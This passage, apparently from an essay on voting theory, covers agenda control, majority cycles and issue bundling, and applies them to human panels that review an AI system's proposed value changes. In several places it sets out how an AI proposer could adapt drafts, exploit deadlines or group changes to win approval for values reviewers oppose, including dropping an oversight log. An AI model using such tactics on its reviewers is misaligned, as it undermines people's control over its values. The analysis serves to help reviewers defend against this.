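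Nobody polled voters in 1860, so Mackie's ranking is also an inference. Bell's small first-choice vote does not prove that he was unpopular as a second choice, especially since many Republicans had been Whigs like him. Still, Riker's cycle requires a specific and very lopsided pattern of preferences, while Douglas needed only about two-thirds of the Bell and Breckinridge voters to beat Lincoln head-to-head.

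The electoral college complicates both accounts. Lincoln needed 152 electoral votes and won outright majorities in states with 169. With the votes as cast, the Democratic split did not elect him, because he would have won even if every vote against him had gone to a single opponent. The conflict over slavery had already cost the Democrats much of the North, and this longer process is better evidence for the power of a new dimension than the question at Freeport or the alleged cycles.

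### What recorded votes can show

A roll call records how each member chose between two options at one moment. To find a cycle among three options, a historian needs to know which option the majority preferred in each of the three pairs, and legislatures rarely vote on all three pairs. In the Powell case, the House never voted between the original bill and no bill. Even a complete set of votes would not show whether members had voted sincerely.

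The historian also has to decide when two votes concerned the same option. Riker detected a cycle at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 among three ways of choosing a president: a joint ballot of both chambers of the legislature, separate ballots in each chamber, and electors in the states. He concluded that electors won because their supporters wanted more intensely to win. Mackie (2003), in *More of Riker's cycles debunked*, argues that Riker treated similar proposals as identical, and that the cycle disappears once they are distinguished. The Convention then gave the question to a committee in which supporters of electors were an overwhelming majority, which would be odd if it had been deadlocked among the three plans.

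Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, takes up a more general difficulty that Mackie raised. Riker held that votes do not reveal what people really want, because any result might be the product of manipulation. But to show that Powell's amendment or Lincoln's question was a successful manipulation, he had to know what the voters wanted. A politician trying to manipulate voters needs much the same knowledge. Riker could defend the case studies by accepting that we can sometimes know voters' preferences, but then he would have to give up the claim that we can learn nothing about them from election results.

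The legal scholar Saul Levmore accepts Mackie's corrections for the sake of argument but denies that they settle much. In *Public Choice Defended* he compares Riker to a doctor whose theory links obesity to heart attacks. If the doctor's own patients never had heart attacks, the theory may still be true, though it has lost its illustrations. Levmore also thinks Congress is a terrible place to look for cycles. Party discipline restricts the options, and members vote yes or no on one motion at a time, so a cycle can exist without appearing in any vote. He expects to find more cycles in primaries with many candidates and in families with three strong-minded members.

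The library board's minutes would likewise show two majority votes and a winner, but no sign of the cycle. Levmore's argument so weakens Mackie's inference from the absence of proven cycles, but it supplies no cases. If the usual procedures hide cycles, we cannot use historical roll calls to determine how common cycles are.

Opinion polls can sometimes supply missing evidence about voters' preferences. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) discusses Warren D. Smith's analysis of the 2009 Romanian presidential election, in which Traian Băsescu narrowly beat Mircea Geoană in the runoff. Smith used campaign polls that also matched them against other candidates, and estimated a probability above 99% that the electorate's majority preferences contained at least one cycle. In one such cycle, majorities preferred Crin Antonescu to Băsescu, Băsescu to Geoană, and Geoană to Antonescu.

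This is better evidence of a cycle than anything in Riker's American cases, because pollsters asked about the missing comparisons. However, Smith published the analysis only online, and the polls did not collect each voter's full ranking. It is also not a case of heresthetics, since nobody is thought to have arranged the cycle. Kurrild-Klitgaard asks whether such cycles are rare or are common but rarely observed, and does not answer the question.

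### Mackie's general argument

Mackie devotes chapter 16 of the book to new dimensions. Overall, he argues that dimensional manipulation, like cycling, agenda control and strategic voting, is not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to undermine democracy. He can still accept that politicians can attempt it and might occasionally succeed.

Dowding thinks the case histories are the best part of the book and finds its treatment of the theory less persuasive. He reports the critics' complaint that Riker's school had surveyed nearly 3,000 years of politics and found only about a dozen examples of agenda manipulation. For each, Mackie argues that the manipulation did not happen or that the evidence for it is very weak. On this view, professional politicians are too shrewd for their rivals to fool them often. Dowding thinks Mackie's strongest claim is that manipulation is uncommon, which is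 easier to defend than the claim that it never works.

Riker's dozen famous examples are a poor basis for judging whether such manipulation is common or rare. He chose them because their outcomes were surprising, so they cannot show how often losing politicians raise a new issue and still lose. But historians would be less likely to notice a manoeuvre that worked quietly, and Mackie's method could only remove cases from Riker's list. Nobody in this dispute counted attempts and successes over a defined set of votes.

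The political scientist Iain McLean gave Riker's work a mixed review in 2002. Drew, Endo and Noguchi, in *The Heresthetic of Local Government Amalgamation*, report that he considered some of Riker's facts disputed and the empirical research his ideas inspired inconclusive. McLean also remarked that historians and politicians had always known about vote-trading and agenda manipulation, which Drew and colleagues take as a reason to concentrate on dimensions, the less familiar part of Riker's work. They add that McLean praised Riker as a teacher, and on that ground they defend his stories, arguing that a story can teach a sound lesson even if its history is flawed.

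### Council mergers in Australia

Drew and colleagues apply the idea to local council mergers in New South Wales, where many residents opposed the state government's plans. They compare two dimensions that a supporter of mergers could emphasise, efficiency and scale. Efficiency means lower costs for each service, a promise opponents can check against the accounts. Scale covers vaguer benefits, such as better regional planning, more qualified staff and greater influence with higher levels of government. The vagueness helps a campaigner because opponents find it harder to produce figures against these benefits.

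Drew and colleagues also advise a government to keep looking for a dimension until it finds one that a majority cares about, and to have an apparently independent body introduce it. Once the government has a winning dimension, they say it should try to keep others out, for example by bringing the decision forward. They mention the rapid mergers in Queensland in 2007, where speed prevented organised resistance. They say opponents will probably raise the loss of local identity or the undemocratic nature of a forced merger.

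The study is weak evidence that new dimensions change outcomes. The mergers in New South Wales were largely unsuccessful, and Drew and colleagues describe how a heresthetician might have done better. They do not measure whether any resident or legislator changed position when the argument moved from efficiency to scale. They acknowledge choosing the facts that best suited their lesson, and compare themselves to teachers who explain gravity to infants without deriving the gravitational constant. Physicists have measured that constant, but there is no comparable measurement of how often a new dimension turns a losing position into a winning one.

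### How often and how freely

The cases reasonably support the claim that a new dimension can change an outcome. Slavery divided a national party, and direct election of senators fell four votes short after a dispute about federal power over elections. Neither result depends on the claims of cycling that Mackie refuted. It is much harder to show that one clever person produced such a result, and harder still to show that the same person could have produced any other result.

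Levmore expects opponents of a majority to have considerable freedom to divide it with new proposals. Suppose a majority wants to send $1 billion in foreign aid to Egypt. An opponent can propose requiring Egypt to spend the money in the United States. If that does not divide the majority, the opponent can propose $1.2 billion, or a condition about fighting terrorism. Unless the majority is "inhumanly homogeneous", Levmore expects some proposal to divide it eventually. Mackie regards a cycle among such similar options as fairly harmless. Levmore replies that the extra $200 million matters to anyone whose project goes unfunded because of it.

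The evidence on how far outcomes move favours Mackie. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, Mackie (2006) cites experiments in which researchers assigned people ideal points in two dimensions and paid them according to how close the group's decision came to their own point. The groups mostly settled near the middle, although theory seemed to predict chaos. William Bianco and colleagues later found that 93% of the outcomes lay in the uncovered set. An option belongs to this set unless some other option beats both it and every option it beats. The set is close to a single point for a large group with opinions concentrated around the centre. It can be large when the ideal points form a ring with nobody in the middle, as they do for reviewers A, B and C, and it shrinks when a few centrists join.

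These findings count against Riker's view that politics is generally unstable, at least for large groups whose members can anticipate what will happen. They are weaker evidence about a small panel facing one drafter. Mackie offers equal access to the agenda as a remedy for agenda control, and the politicians in Riker's stories had much of that access. A senator who disliked Depew's addition could move a different one, and the House could try again on school aid in 1957. Reviewers who can only accept or reject an AI system's drafts do not have that remedy.

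## What a proposer gains by adapting each proposal to the last vote

Reviewers in that position might still protect themselves by considering what outcome each yes vote would eventually lead to, which B did not do in the three-reviewer example. Whether this helps depends largely on whether the proposer must announce her proposals in advance.

### Voting against a known list

The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast gave the older answer in 1984. In their model, the proposer announces a complete list of proposals before the first vote and cannot change it afterwards. At each vote, the voters work out which final outcome each option will lead to and vote for the option whose outcome they prefer.

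Their result uses a relation called covering. Option x covers option y if a majority prefers x to y, and every option that a majority prefers to x is also one that a majority prefers to y. Against voters who look ahead, a proposer with a fixed list can get only options that the status quo does not cover.

Suppose a majority prefers the status quo to the option the proposer wants. She then needs to threaten a later proposal that would beat the status quo but lose to her option. Voters might accept her option to avoid that proposal. If the status quo covers her option, no such proposal exists, because anything that beats the status quo also beats her option.

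An early version of the work, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), concludes that how an agenda is built limits what majorities can choose. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, showed that the possible outcomes can be fewer still, and they form the Banks set described earlier. But these results concern agendas in which each new proposal faces the winner of the previous vote. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that committees, including those in Congress, often use other kinds of agenda, some of which give the proposer more influence even over strategic voters.

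### Three votes on four options

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023, the published version of their 2022 paper) replaces the fixed list with a proposer who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. This gives her flexibility, but she can no longer make binding threats, so it is not obvious in advance whether she gains.

In the paper's main example, three voters, whom we'll call Dana, Emil and Fay, choose among options w, x, y and z. The proposer has no vote. The status quo is initially z, and there are exactly three votes. The winner of each vote becomes the status quo for the next.

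| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | z | w | x | y |
| Emil | x | y | z | w |
| Fay | y | z | w | x |
| Proposer | w | x | y | z |

Majorities prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x, so the proposer could lead short-sighted voters from z to w in three steps, even though all three voters prefer z to w. With a fixed list she could not get w from far-sighted voters, because z covers w, meaning that z beats w and so does y, the only option that beats z. Her best list has x first and y second. If x fails, y will beat z in the next vote, so Dana and Emil, who both prefer x to y, vote for x.

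Without a list, the voters have to predict her proposals, which they do by working backwards from the third and last vote. In that vote, she will propose her favourite among the options that can beat the status quo. She will propose y if the status quo is then z, x if it is y, and w if it is x.

In the second vote, if z is still the status quo, she proposes y. Approval leads to x in the final vote, and rejection leads to y. Dana and Emil prefer x, so they approve. If y is already the status quo, she proposes x. Approval then leads to w in the final vote, and rejection leads to x. Dana and Fay prefer w, so they approve.

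In the first vote she proposes y against z. The voters now know that y leads to w and that z leads to x. Dana and Fay prefer w to x, so y passes, and two votes later the group has w.

Dana has voted for her worst option over her best one, and she was right to, given what the others will do. Fay does the same in the second vote. All three voters would gain from a pact to reject every proposal and keep z, but Dana knows from the start that Emil and Fay would both want to break it in the last vote, because they prefer y to z.

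The proposer gets y if there is one vote, x if there are two and w if there are three or more. With three votes ahead, she can open with w instead of moving there gradually, and Dana and Fay will accept it because rejection would lead to x. Ali and colleagues also show that ending the process at the first approval generally does not change the outcome.

### When the proposer is never stuck

The example works because, for every option except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. Ali and colleagues call such a decision manipulable. Their main theorem assumes a finite set of options and no ties in anyone's ranking. If the number of rounds is at least the number of options minus one, the proposer gets her favourite from every starting point if and only if the decision is manipulable.

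In a second example, where the condition fails, Ali and colleagues change some of the majorities so that x beats both w and z, and w beats y. No move from x now pleases both the proposer and a majority. Starting from z, she gets x and nothing better, however many rounds there are.

Here a fixed list would have served her better. She could have announced w first and y second, and a majority would have accepted w to avoid y. Without the list, the threat of y is not credible, because everyone knows she would propose x if w failed, since she prefers x to y. Adapting therefore helps a proposer in some decisions and hurts her in others, and it guarantees her favourite only in manipulable ones.

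### Why the third dimension matters

A decision among a short list of options is by no means always manipulable, but a decision on continuous scales almost always is once there are at least three dimensions. Ali and colleagues assume that everyone prefers options closer to their ideal point. With three dimensions, the decision is then manipulable if no four ideal points, including the proposer's, lie in the same plane. With more than three, this condition must hold for every set of three dimensions. Ideal points chosen at random meet the condition with probability one, and the proposer can then get as close to her ideal point as she likes, given enough rounds.

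The proof starts with small moves away from the status quo. Some bring the proposer closer to her ideal point and others take her farther away. Between them are sideways moves, which barely change her distance from it. In three dimensions the sideways moves form a plane, and voters usually disagree enough about directions within it that some move pleases a majority. The proposer tilts that move towards her ideal point so that she gains too, and if the tilt is small enough, the majority still gains.

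In two dimensions, the sideways moves form only a line. If the status quo is the median of the voters' favourite points on that line, no sideways move can win a majority, and the proposer is stuck. Such positions always exist when her ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points.

A proposer who gets stuck may still end up close to her goal. If the proposer facing reviewers A, B and C had an ideal point of (10,9), she could move from the baseline at (4,5) to a point just short of (8,9), and from there to about (9.1,8.1). No majority would then approve a move closer to her ideal point, but she would be only 1.3 units away from it. A and B would both prefer the baseline to this outcome.

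The difference between two and three dimensions explains why a proposer can gain by reopening an issue that is already settled as she likes. Suppose overriding and volunteered reasoning are in dispute, and the rule on how long the system keeps conversation records suits her perfectly. If she includes record-keeping, she can concede something on it to win a majority for changes on the other two issues. She can later recover the concession with a different majority and end up with what she wants on all three. This works only if the reviewers care about record-keeping, because otherwise the concession wins no votes.

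The result holds even when the voters almost agree and the proposer wants something far from what any of them want. Under a fixed list, agreement protects the voters. Ali and colleagues cite McKelvey's 1986 result that the outcome then stays near the original status quo, and that the distance shrinks to zero as the voters' ideal points converge.

Agreement among the voters still slows the proposer down. Each round can change the outcome at most once, and only to something a majority prefers, so the limit that Feld and colleagues found on each vote applies here too. In three dimensions the yolk is a sphere. If its radius is 0.1, each round can take the outcome at most 0.2 farther from its centre, and she needs at least 25 rounds to get five points away. A theorem about "enough rounds" may therefore matter little in practice for a panel whose members nearly agree and meet four times a year.

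The proposer needs far fewer rounds if the decision includes something divisible, such as money. Any decision becomes manipulable when she can add transfers, provided no single voter has a veto. With n voters and q votes needed for approval, n/(n−q) rounds, rounded up, are enough. For a panel of nine, that means three rounds if approval requires six votes and nine rounds if it requires eight. In each round, the proposer takes the shares of up to n−q voters, whose consent she does not need. This result requires voters to break ties consistently. Ali and colleagues construct an exception with three voters, in which one keeps her share because the others break ties differently in early and late rounds.

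### Who drafts last

Voters in the model cannot write proposals. Ali and colleagues mention a 2006 study by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo in which proposers take turns handing out local projects, and the last proposer is effectively a dictator.

The same effect occurs with the four options. Suppose the original proposer drafts the first two proposals and one of the voters drafts the third. The outcome is then the last drafter's favourite, which is z for Dana, x for Emil and y for Fay. If Dana drafts last, the original proposer gains nothing from her two rounds.

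*Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2014) finds this advantage when the options have a suitable order, but not in general. In some cases, a player would rather not have the chance to propose.

An AI system would be the sole proposer if reviewers could only approve or reject its drafts, but not if the developer's staff also wrote drafts. Judging by the four options, a staff draft would help the reviewers more at the end of the process than at the beginning.

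### What the two sides know about each other

Ali and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, studies a proposer who has to learn the voters' preferences from the proposals they reject. The proposer wants to raise a policy as far above the status quo as she can. All the voters want to raise it too, but she does not know by how much. The process ends the first time they approve a proposal.

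A rejection suggests to the proposer that the voters want only a small increase, so she lowers her next proposal. This gives voters who want a large increase a reason to reject and wait for a more moderate proposal. The economist Ronald Coase described the same problem in 1972 for a monopolist selling durable goods. Customers who expect a discount wait for it, and in the extreme case the monopolist loses all power over the price.

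Evdokimov finds that a proposer often keeps some of her power. Suppose the status quo is 0, the proposer wants a high outcome, and a single voter has an ideal point of either 2 or 5. The voter would accept anything up to 4 if the ideal point is 2 and up to 10 if it is 5, because those points are as far from the ideal as the status quo is. A proposer who knew the ideal point would get 4 or 10. If she has to find it out and the voter hardly minds waiting, she gets 4 or about 6. The voter with the higher ideal point accepts 6 because waiting would bring 4, which is equally far from 5. If the two possible ideal points were 3 and 5, the proposer would get about 6 in either case, so she would lose her power to tell the two kinds of voter apart.

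A panel may protect itself less well than a single voter. If the members are equally well informed and approval needs at least two of them, there can be an equilibrium in which the proposer does as well as if she knew their preferences. Evdokimov calculates the proposer's best equilibrium outcome, so other equilibria may be worse for her. The policies in his model also lie on one dimension, so the result does not show how uncertainty would affect a proposer who relies on majority cycles.

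An AI system would have to estimate the reviewers' preferences from earlier votes and written comments, and each rejection would improve the estimate. It is more doubtful that the reviewers would know the system's preferences. Dana could look ahead because she knew how the proposer ranked the four options, but people may be reviewing an AI system's proposed values partly because they are unsure what it would favour. If they cannot predict its next draft, they have to vote on the current draft alone, as short-sighted reviewers do.

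### Deadlines and open-ended processes

The known last round is more important than it looks. The process that Anesi and Seidmann study has no such round. Amendments continue until the proposer stops or fails to win a vote, and the current status quo takes effect only then.

Ali and colleagues apply this procedure to the four options and find that, starting from z, the proposer gets only y. Once y is the status quo, Emil and Fay refuse to replace it with x, because they know the proposer would then go on from x to w, and both prefer y to w. She would gain from promising to stop at x, but nobody would believe her. A last round makes the promise believable, because she can offer x when no further proposal can follow.

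Ali and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of options without ties, additional rounds never hurt the proposer as long as the number of rounds is limited. Removing the limit never helps her, and can leave her worse off than a single round would. A proposer may therefore want to create a deadline, which Ali and colleagues suggest she could do by provoking a crisis or by attaching her proposal to a matter that has a date, such as raising the government's debt ceiling. The deadline can be uncertain at first, provided everyone learns it enough rounds before the end.

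A developer who settles a model's values before a fixed release date works to a deadline of this kind, but the releases themselves may continue with no obvious end. Reviewers who expect the next release to reopen every question are closer to the open-ended case, and have more reason to refuse a tempting first step. Ali and colleagues would probably treat each release as a separate decision, as they do with annual budgets. That seems right if the reviewers care mainly about how the current version behaves, and less so if they care about how later versions will behave.

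### Reviewers who reason differently

In the four-option example, the same three proposals succeed whether all the voters look ahead or none do. If only some of them do, the outcome can change. Suppose Dana compares each proposal only with the current status quo, and the others know this. She never votes to replace z, her favourite, and the proposer gets no further than y. But if Emil is the short-sighted voter instead, the proposer gets w in two rounds rather than three. The proposer first offers x, which Emil prefers to z. Dana also supports x because she foresees that it leads to w and that rejecting it would lead to y.

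A real panel is likely to be mixed, and training its members to look ahead could help or harm it. Ali and colleagues cite research finding that chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence, and a separate study finding that interest groups give more to the campaigns of legislators with procedural power. Both findings fit the model, but they also fit much weaker agenda control, in which chairs rarely get their favourite outcome.

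The proposer, by contrast, needs little foresight. In the simplest equilibrium, she treats every round as if it were the last and proposes her favorite of the options that can pass. An AI system could do the same without a long-term plan if it ranked possible drafts consistently and always submitted the highest-ranked one that it expected reviewers to approve.

The AI system would need to keep the same ranking of options throughout, though, and this is where value changes differ most from Ali and colleagues' examples. A committee chair's preferences stay the same when her bill passes. But if reviewers approve an amendment to the system's values and the developer trains the system to adopt it, the system may rank the remaining options differently when it writes the next draft. The theorem does not cover a proposer whose favourite option changes with each approval.

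## Combining and dividing questions

In AD 105 the Roman consul Afranius Dexter died a violent death. Nobody knew whether his household had murdered him or had killed him on his own orders, and the Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen (former slaves). The senator Pliny the Younger proposed releasing them. A second group of senators wanted to banish them to an island, and a third wanted to execute them.

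The supporters of banishment and of death sat together so that they could defeat release first and settle their own disagreement afterwards. Pliny demanded a separate count for each of the three proposals. The Senate had made another member divide a motion because it dealt with both the freedmen and the slaves, and Pliny argued that if one man's motion had to be divided, the Senate should not count together two men who wanted different sentences. Pliny got his way, but the senator who had proposed death then dropped his motion and joined the supporters of banishment, and his followers went with him.

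Riker retold the story in *The Art of Political Manipulation* as an attempt to win by regrouping the vote. Whitton (2010), in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, suggests, for illustration, that 45% favored release, 25% banishment and 30% death. If the two harsher groups vote together, release loses 55 to 45. Pliny's side would then presumably back banishment as the milder penalty, and it would beat death 70 to 30. In a three-way count, release wins with 45% if everyone votes for their first choice, so Pliny's plan depended on the supporters of death doing so. When they moved to banishment, release lost 55 to 45, as it would have under the grouping he had objected to. Strategic voting thus gave the win to banishment, which is the Condorcet winner on these numbers.

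Pliny never states the result outright. Whitton infers that banishment won, but in a conference abstract, *The art of persuasion in Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, he credits Pliny with securing an acquittal. Banishment fits Pliny's closing remark better, since he says that the third proposal could not defeat both of the others, so its supporters chose which one it would lose to. TheCollector's *Did Pliny the Younger Attempt to Rig the Vote* describes Pliny as presiding over the meeting, which would have given him some control of the agenda, but in his own account he is a senator making a demand.

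The Senate could choose only one of Pliny's three options. Someone who drafts value changes usually has several questions that could all pass or all fail, and decides which to put to the same vote.

### Bundles of unrelated questions

In the simplest case, reviewers have separable preferences, meaning that nobody's view of one change depends on what happens to the others. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023) study this case in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*. They assume that each voter cares equally about every question and votes for a bundle if she likes more than half of its parts. Their first example has five voters and a bundle of three parts.

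| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Whole bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Voter 5 | No | No | No | No |
| Result | 4–1 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 3–2 |

The bundle passes, although a majority opposes two of its three parts. Jones and colleagues score this outcome in two ways. Their issue score is the number of parts decided as separate votes would have decided them, minus the number decided the other way, divided by the total number of parts. Here it is (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3. Their utility score counts +1 each time a voter gets what she wants on a part and −1 each time she does not, averaged over all voters and parts. The table has eight yeses and seven noes, so passing the bundle scores 1/15 and rejecting it would have scored −1/15. On this measure, the panel was right to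 pass the bundle if it could only accept or reject it whole, but three separate votes would have scored 1/3.

Even unanimous support for a bundle does not guarantee that a majority supports most of its parts. In another example, seven voters unanimously reject a bundle of nine parts because each voter dislikes five of them, yet seven of the parts would have passed separately by 4–3. If we swap every yes and no, the voters unanimously approve the bundle even though a majority opposes seven of its nine parts.

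When seven voters unanimously approve a nine-part bundle, the vote guarantees majority support for only two of the parts. Each voter must like at least five parts, which makes at least 35 favourable opinions. Twenty-seven of these can be spread across the nine parts, three each, without giving any part a majority. The other eight could all go to just two parts, which would then have unanimous support. If the bundle passes 5–2, there may be only 25 favourable opinions, so a majority may oppose every part.

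A unanimity rule protects each reviewer on a panel from any bundle that she likes less than the status quo, but a proposer can still attach unpopular changes to popular ones, as long as every reviewer comes out slightly ahead.

### The Ostrogorski and Anscombe paradoxes

Social choice theorists call it the Ostrogorski paradox when a bundle passes even though a majority opposes each of its parts. Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt analysed it under that name in 1976. It can occur with only five voters and three questions. Suppose three reviewers each want two of three changes, each leaving out a different one, and two reviewers want none. Each change fails 2–3 on its own, but the bundle of all three passes 3–2 because three reviewers want most of it.

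Separate votes may be less fair here than they seem. If the panel votes separately and rejects everything, the three reviewers who wanted changes each lose on two of the three questions, so a majority of the panel is on the losing side most of the time. This is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. On this panel, the proposer can avoid one paradox only by accepting the other.

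Anscombe's paradox requires fairly close votes. If more than half of the voters each lose on more than half of the questions, more than a quarter of all votes cast must be on the losing side. The paradox therefore cannot happen when the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the vote, which Carl Wagner called the rule of three-fourths in 1983. In the example, the winning side averages 60%.

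Joseph Kadane published a result in 1972 that supports dividing questions. As Jones and colleagues report it, if the rules automatically divide every bundle, the combination of the median positions on each question is a Condorcet winner. On a yes-or-no question the median position is the majority's, so for our five reviewers the winning combination is to reject all three changes. Only the full bundle beats it, and nobody votes on the full bundle under automatic division.

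Without that rule, the panel has a majority cycle. It could adopt all three changes in one vote and then repeal them one at a time, each by a 3–2 vote, until it was back where it started. The same weakness allowed the joint move on overriding and volunteered reasoning to pass, although neither half could have passed alone.

### Dividing as a manoeuvre

A proposer can also gain by dividing a bundle into groups instead of single questions, so a panel that distrusts bundles should not welcome every division. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with seven people ordering a pizza. Three are vegetarians, three want only meat, and one eats everything. They reject a pizza with all the toppings by 1–6. The owner then asks whether they would like just the meat toppings, and they agree 4–3. When he asks about just the vegetables, they agree 4–3 again, and so end up ordering the pizza they rejected.

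In the numerical version there are fifteen toppings. Each of the six unhappy diners likes seven and dislikes eight, so each slightly prefers a plain pizza to one with everything. The seventh likes all fifteen, so the full pizza is better for the group than the plain one by the utility score. Twelve of the fifteen toppings would have passed in separate votes. Dividing the question here moved the result closer to what majorities want on each topping, but nearly everyone likes that result less than a plain pizza. Jones and colleagues also split randomly generated bundles in two at random. The votes on both halves went the opposite way from the vote on the whole in roughly 3% to 9% of cases, depending on the numbers of voters and issues.

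Even a division that looks sensible can fail. Suppose a chair knows which changes have majority support and puts those in one bundle and the rest in another, expecting the first to pass and the second to fail. Jones and colleagues construct a case in which a panel of thirteen votes on twenty-one changes, eleven of them with majority support. The popular bundle gets two votes and the unpopular one passes 10–3, so the panel decides all twenty-one changes against the majority.

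### How often a proposer can do this

To find out how easy this manipulation is outside constructed cases, Jones and colleagues generated random opinions on thirteen issues and searched for the grouping that would suit a proposer who had no vote and opposed the majority on every issue. Each issue had to be voted on in exactly one group, and each group had to contain an odd number of issues to avoid ties. For almost every set of opinions, some grouping decided more than two-thirds of the issues against the majority, and in the most extreme case it decided twelve of the thirteen that way.

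The technique resembles gerrymandering, in which a party draws electoral districts so that its opponents win a few seats by large margins and narrowly lose the rest. The proposer groups the changes so that support for the popular ones falls just short in as many bundles as possible, and concentrates the remaining support in bundles where it does her no harm.

Real opinions are less random, because people who agree on taxes often agree on guns too. Jones and colleagues therefore used answers from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey to simulate 1,000 committees, each with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and eleven others. The answers covered eleven issues, including immigration, assault weapons and health spending. For every committee, the issues could be grouped so that the majority lost on most of them. The proposer's best grouping defeated the majority on seven or eight issues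 in most committees, and on ten in one committee.

Some of their choices make the committees look more vulnerable than real ones. They began with fifteen issues and dropped the four on which people agreed most, to keep the search manageable. They also excluded anyone who was neutral on any of the remaining eleven, which left 844 of about 8,300 respondents, only 130 of them Republicans. The committees therefore share many members and consist of unusually opinionated people. It is still striking that every committee was exploitable, but we cannot infer from this how vulnerable a panel with many neutral members would be.

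Bundling does much less harm when nobody chooses the grouping strategically. If each of n voters is equally likely to like or dislike each of m issues, a single bundle has an expected utility score of about 2/(π√(nm)), or about 0.006 with 101 voters and 101 issues. This is tiny, but it is positive because a bundle is more likely to pass when people like more of it. Splitting the bundle at random into k groups multiplies the expected score by about √k, so four groups score about twice as high as one. Splitting helps less when voters mostly agree. If each voter likes each issue with a probability of 60%, a single large bundle already scores about 0.2, and its result matches the separate votes on nearly every issue.

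Jones and colleagues show that there could be laws that majorities would reject if legislatures voted on them piece by piece, and that an informed opponent of the majority could write such laws. They also conclude that majorities would reject a high proportion of existing law this way, but that does not follow. In their simulations, bundles that nobody had designed matched the majority's position on slightly more than half of the issues.

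### What the proposer has to know

Sincere voting is a fairly safe assumption in this model because, with separable preferences and a single yes-or-no vote on each bundle, a voter gains nothing by voting against a bundle she likes.

The assumption that reviewers weigh every part of a bundle equally is more doubtful. If a reviewer cares about one part far more than the rest, that part decides her vote, and the proposer cannot outweigh it with several small concessions. But unequal weights also let the proposer get a reviewer to accept something she mildly dislikes by attaching it to the one thing she badly wants. They also encourage reviewers to trade votes, which the model leaves out.

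The proposer must also know everybody's opinion on every issue. Finding the best grouping is easier, since eleven issues can form only 678,570 groupings and a computer can check them all. Many of the manipulated bundles pass or fail by one vote, and several voters like only one more part of a bundle than they dislike, so a few wrong guesses about the panel could spoil the plan. A proposer who wants just one unpopular change needs much less information than one who opposes the majority on everything, because she only has to find a few popular changes to attach it to.

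Jones and colleagues recommend that a developer who has collected the reviewers' opinions on every issue use them to decide each issue separately. Those opinions would let a proposer design harmful bundles, but they also make bundling unnecessary. The advice depends on the issues being separable, meaning that a reviewer's opinion on one doesn't depend on how the others are decided, but sets of values often contain rules that depend on one another.

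### When one change alters the value of another

Suppose an AI system may withhold only a few listed items of information, and a log records every time it does so. Change X would let it withhold any information it judges harmful. Change Y would remove the log. Three reviewers, Gita, Hal and Iris, rank the four possible results.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | X only | Neither | Y only | Both |
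| Hal | Y only | Neither | X only | Both |
| Iris | Both | X only | Y only | Neither |

Gita wants the system to have the wider power, provided people can check how that power is used. Hal opposes the wider power. He also wants to drop the log, because it stores users' questions and has little to record while the system withholds so few items. Iris trusts the system and wants both changes. Gita and Hal agree that the worst result would be a system that can withhold items at its own discretion and keeps no log.

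If the panel votes on the changes separately and each reviewer votes in line with their favourite result, X passes with the votes of Gita and Iris, and Y passes with those of Hal and Iris. The panel therefore adopts both changes, although that result is the Condorcet loser, since it would lose 1–2 to each of the other three. X only is the Condorcet winner, since it would beat every other result 2–1. A single vote on the bundle would have kept the status quo, which Gita and Hal prefer to adopting both changes, but it would not have let the panel choose X only.

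Lacy and Niou (2000) show in *A Problem with Referendums* that when some voters have nonseparable preferences, separate majority votes may miss a Condorcet winner, select a Condorcet loser, or even select a result that every voter ranks last. Suppose a developer proposes three new powers for an AI system. Each of three reviewers wants a different pair of them, and all three reviewers think granting all the powers would be the worst result. If they vote on each power separately, each passes 2–1 and the system gets all three.

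A milder version of the problem remains when preferences are separable. In *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003), the three voters cast the same votes, but each always welcomes two of the proposals and always opposes the other one. If each dislikes the proposal she opposes more than she values the other two together, all three voters would rather reject everything than accept everything. The equal weights in Jones and colleagues' model exclude this case, because a voter who gets two proposals she likes and one she dislikes is always better off than if all three had failed.

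Özkal-Sanver and Sanver prove that majority voting on each question is guaranteed to avoid such unanimous regret only when there are two questions and an odd number of voters. The two winning majorities then share at least one voter, who got exactly the combination she wanted and so cannot prefer another. With three questions, any two majorities still overlap, but no voter may belong to all three. Raising the panel's threshold does not solve the problem, because with three or more questions, no rule that treats all voters alike and is the same for every question avoids unanimous regret for every set of separable preferences.

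### A combination few people voted for

The condition in that proof is called the paradox of multiple elections, which occurs when separate votes produce a combination that no voter chose. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, looked for it in the ballots that about 1.7 million people in Los Angeles County cast on 28 statewide propositions in 1990.

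They focused on three environmental propositions. The first restricted logging and authorised $742 million in bonds to buy redwood forests, the second authorised $340 million for water projects, and the third authorised $437 million for parks and recreation. Among these voters, the first and third won and the second narrowly lost. Only 99,176 people, or 5.9%, voted for that combination, which ranked fifth of the eight possible combinations, while 430,807 voted yes to all three and 422,916 voted no to all three.

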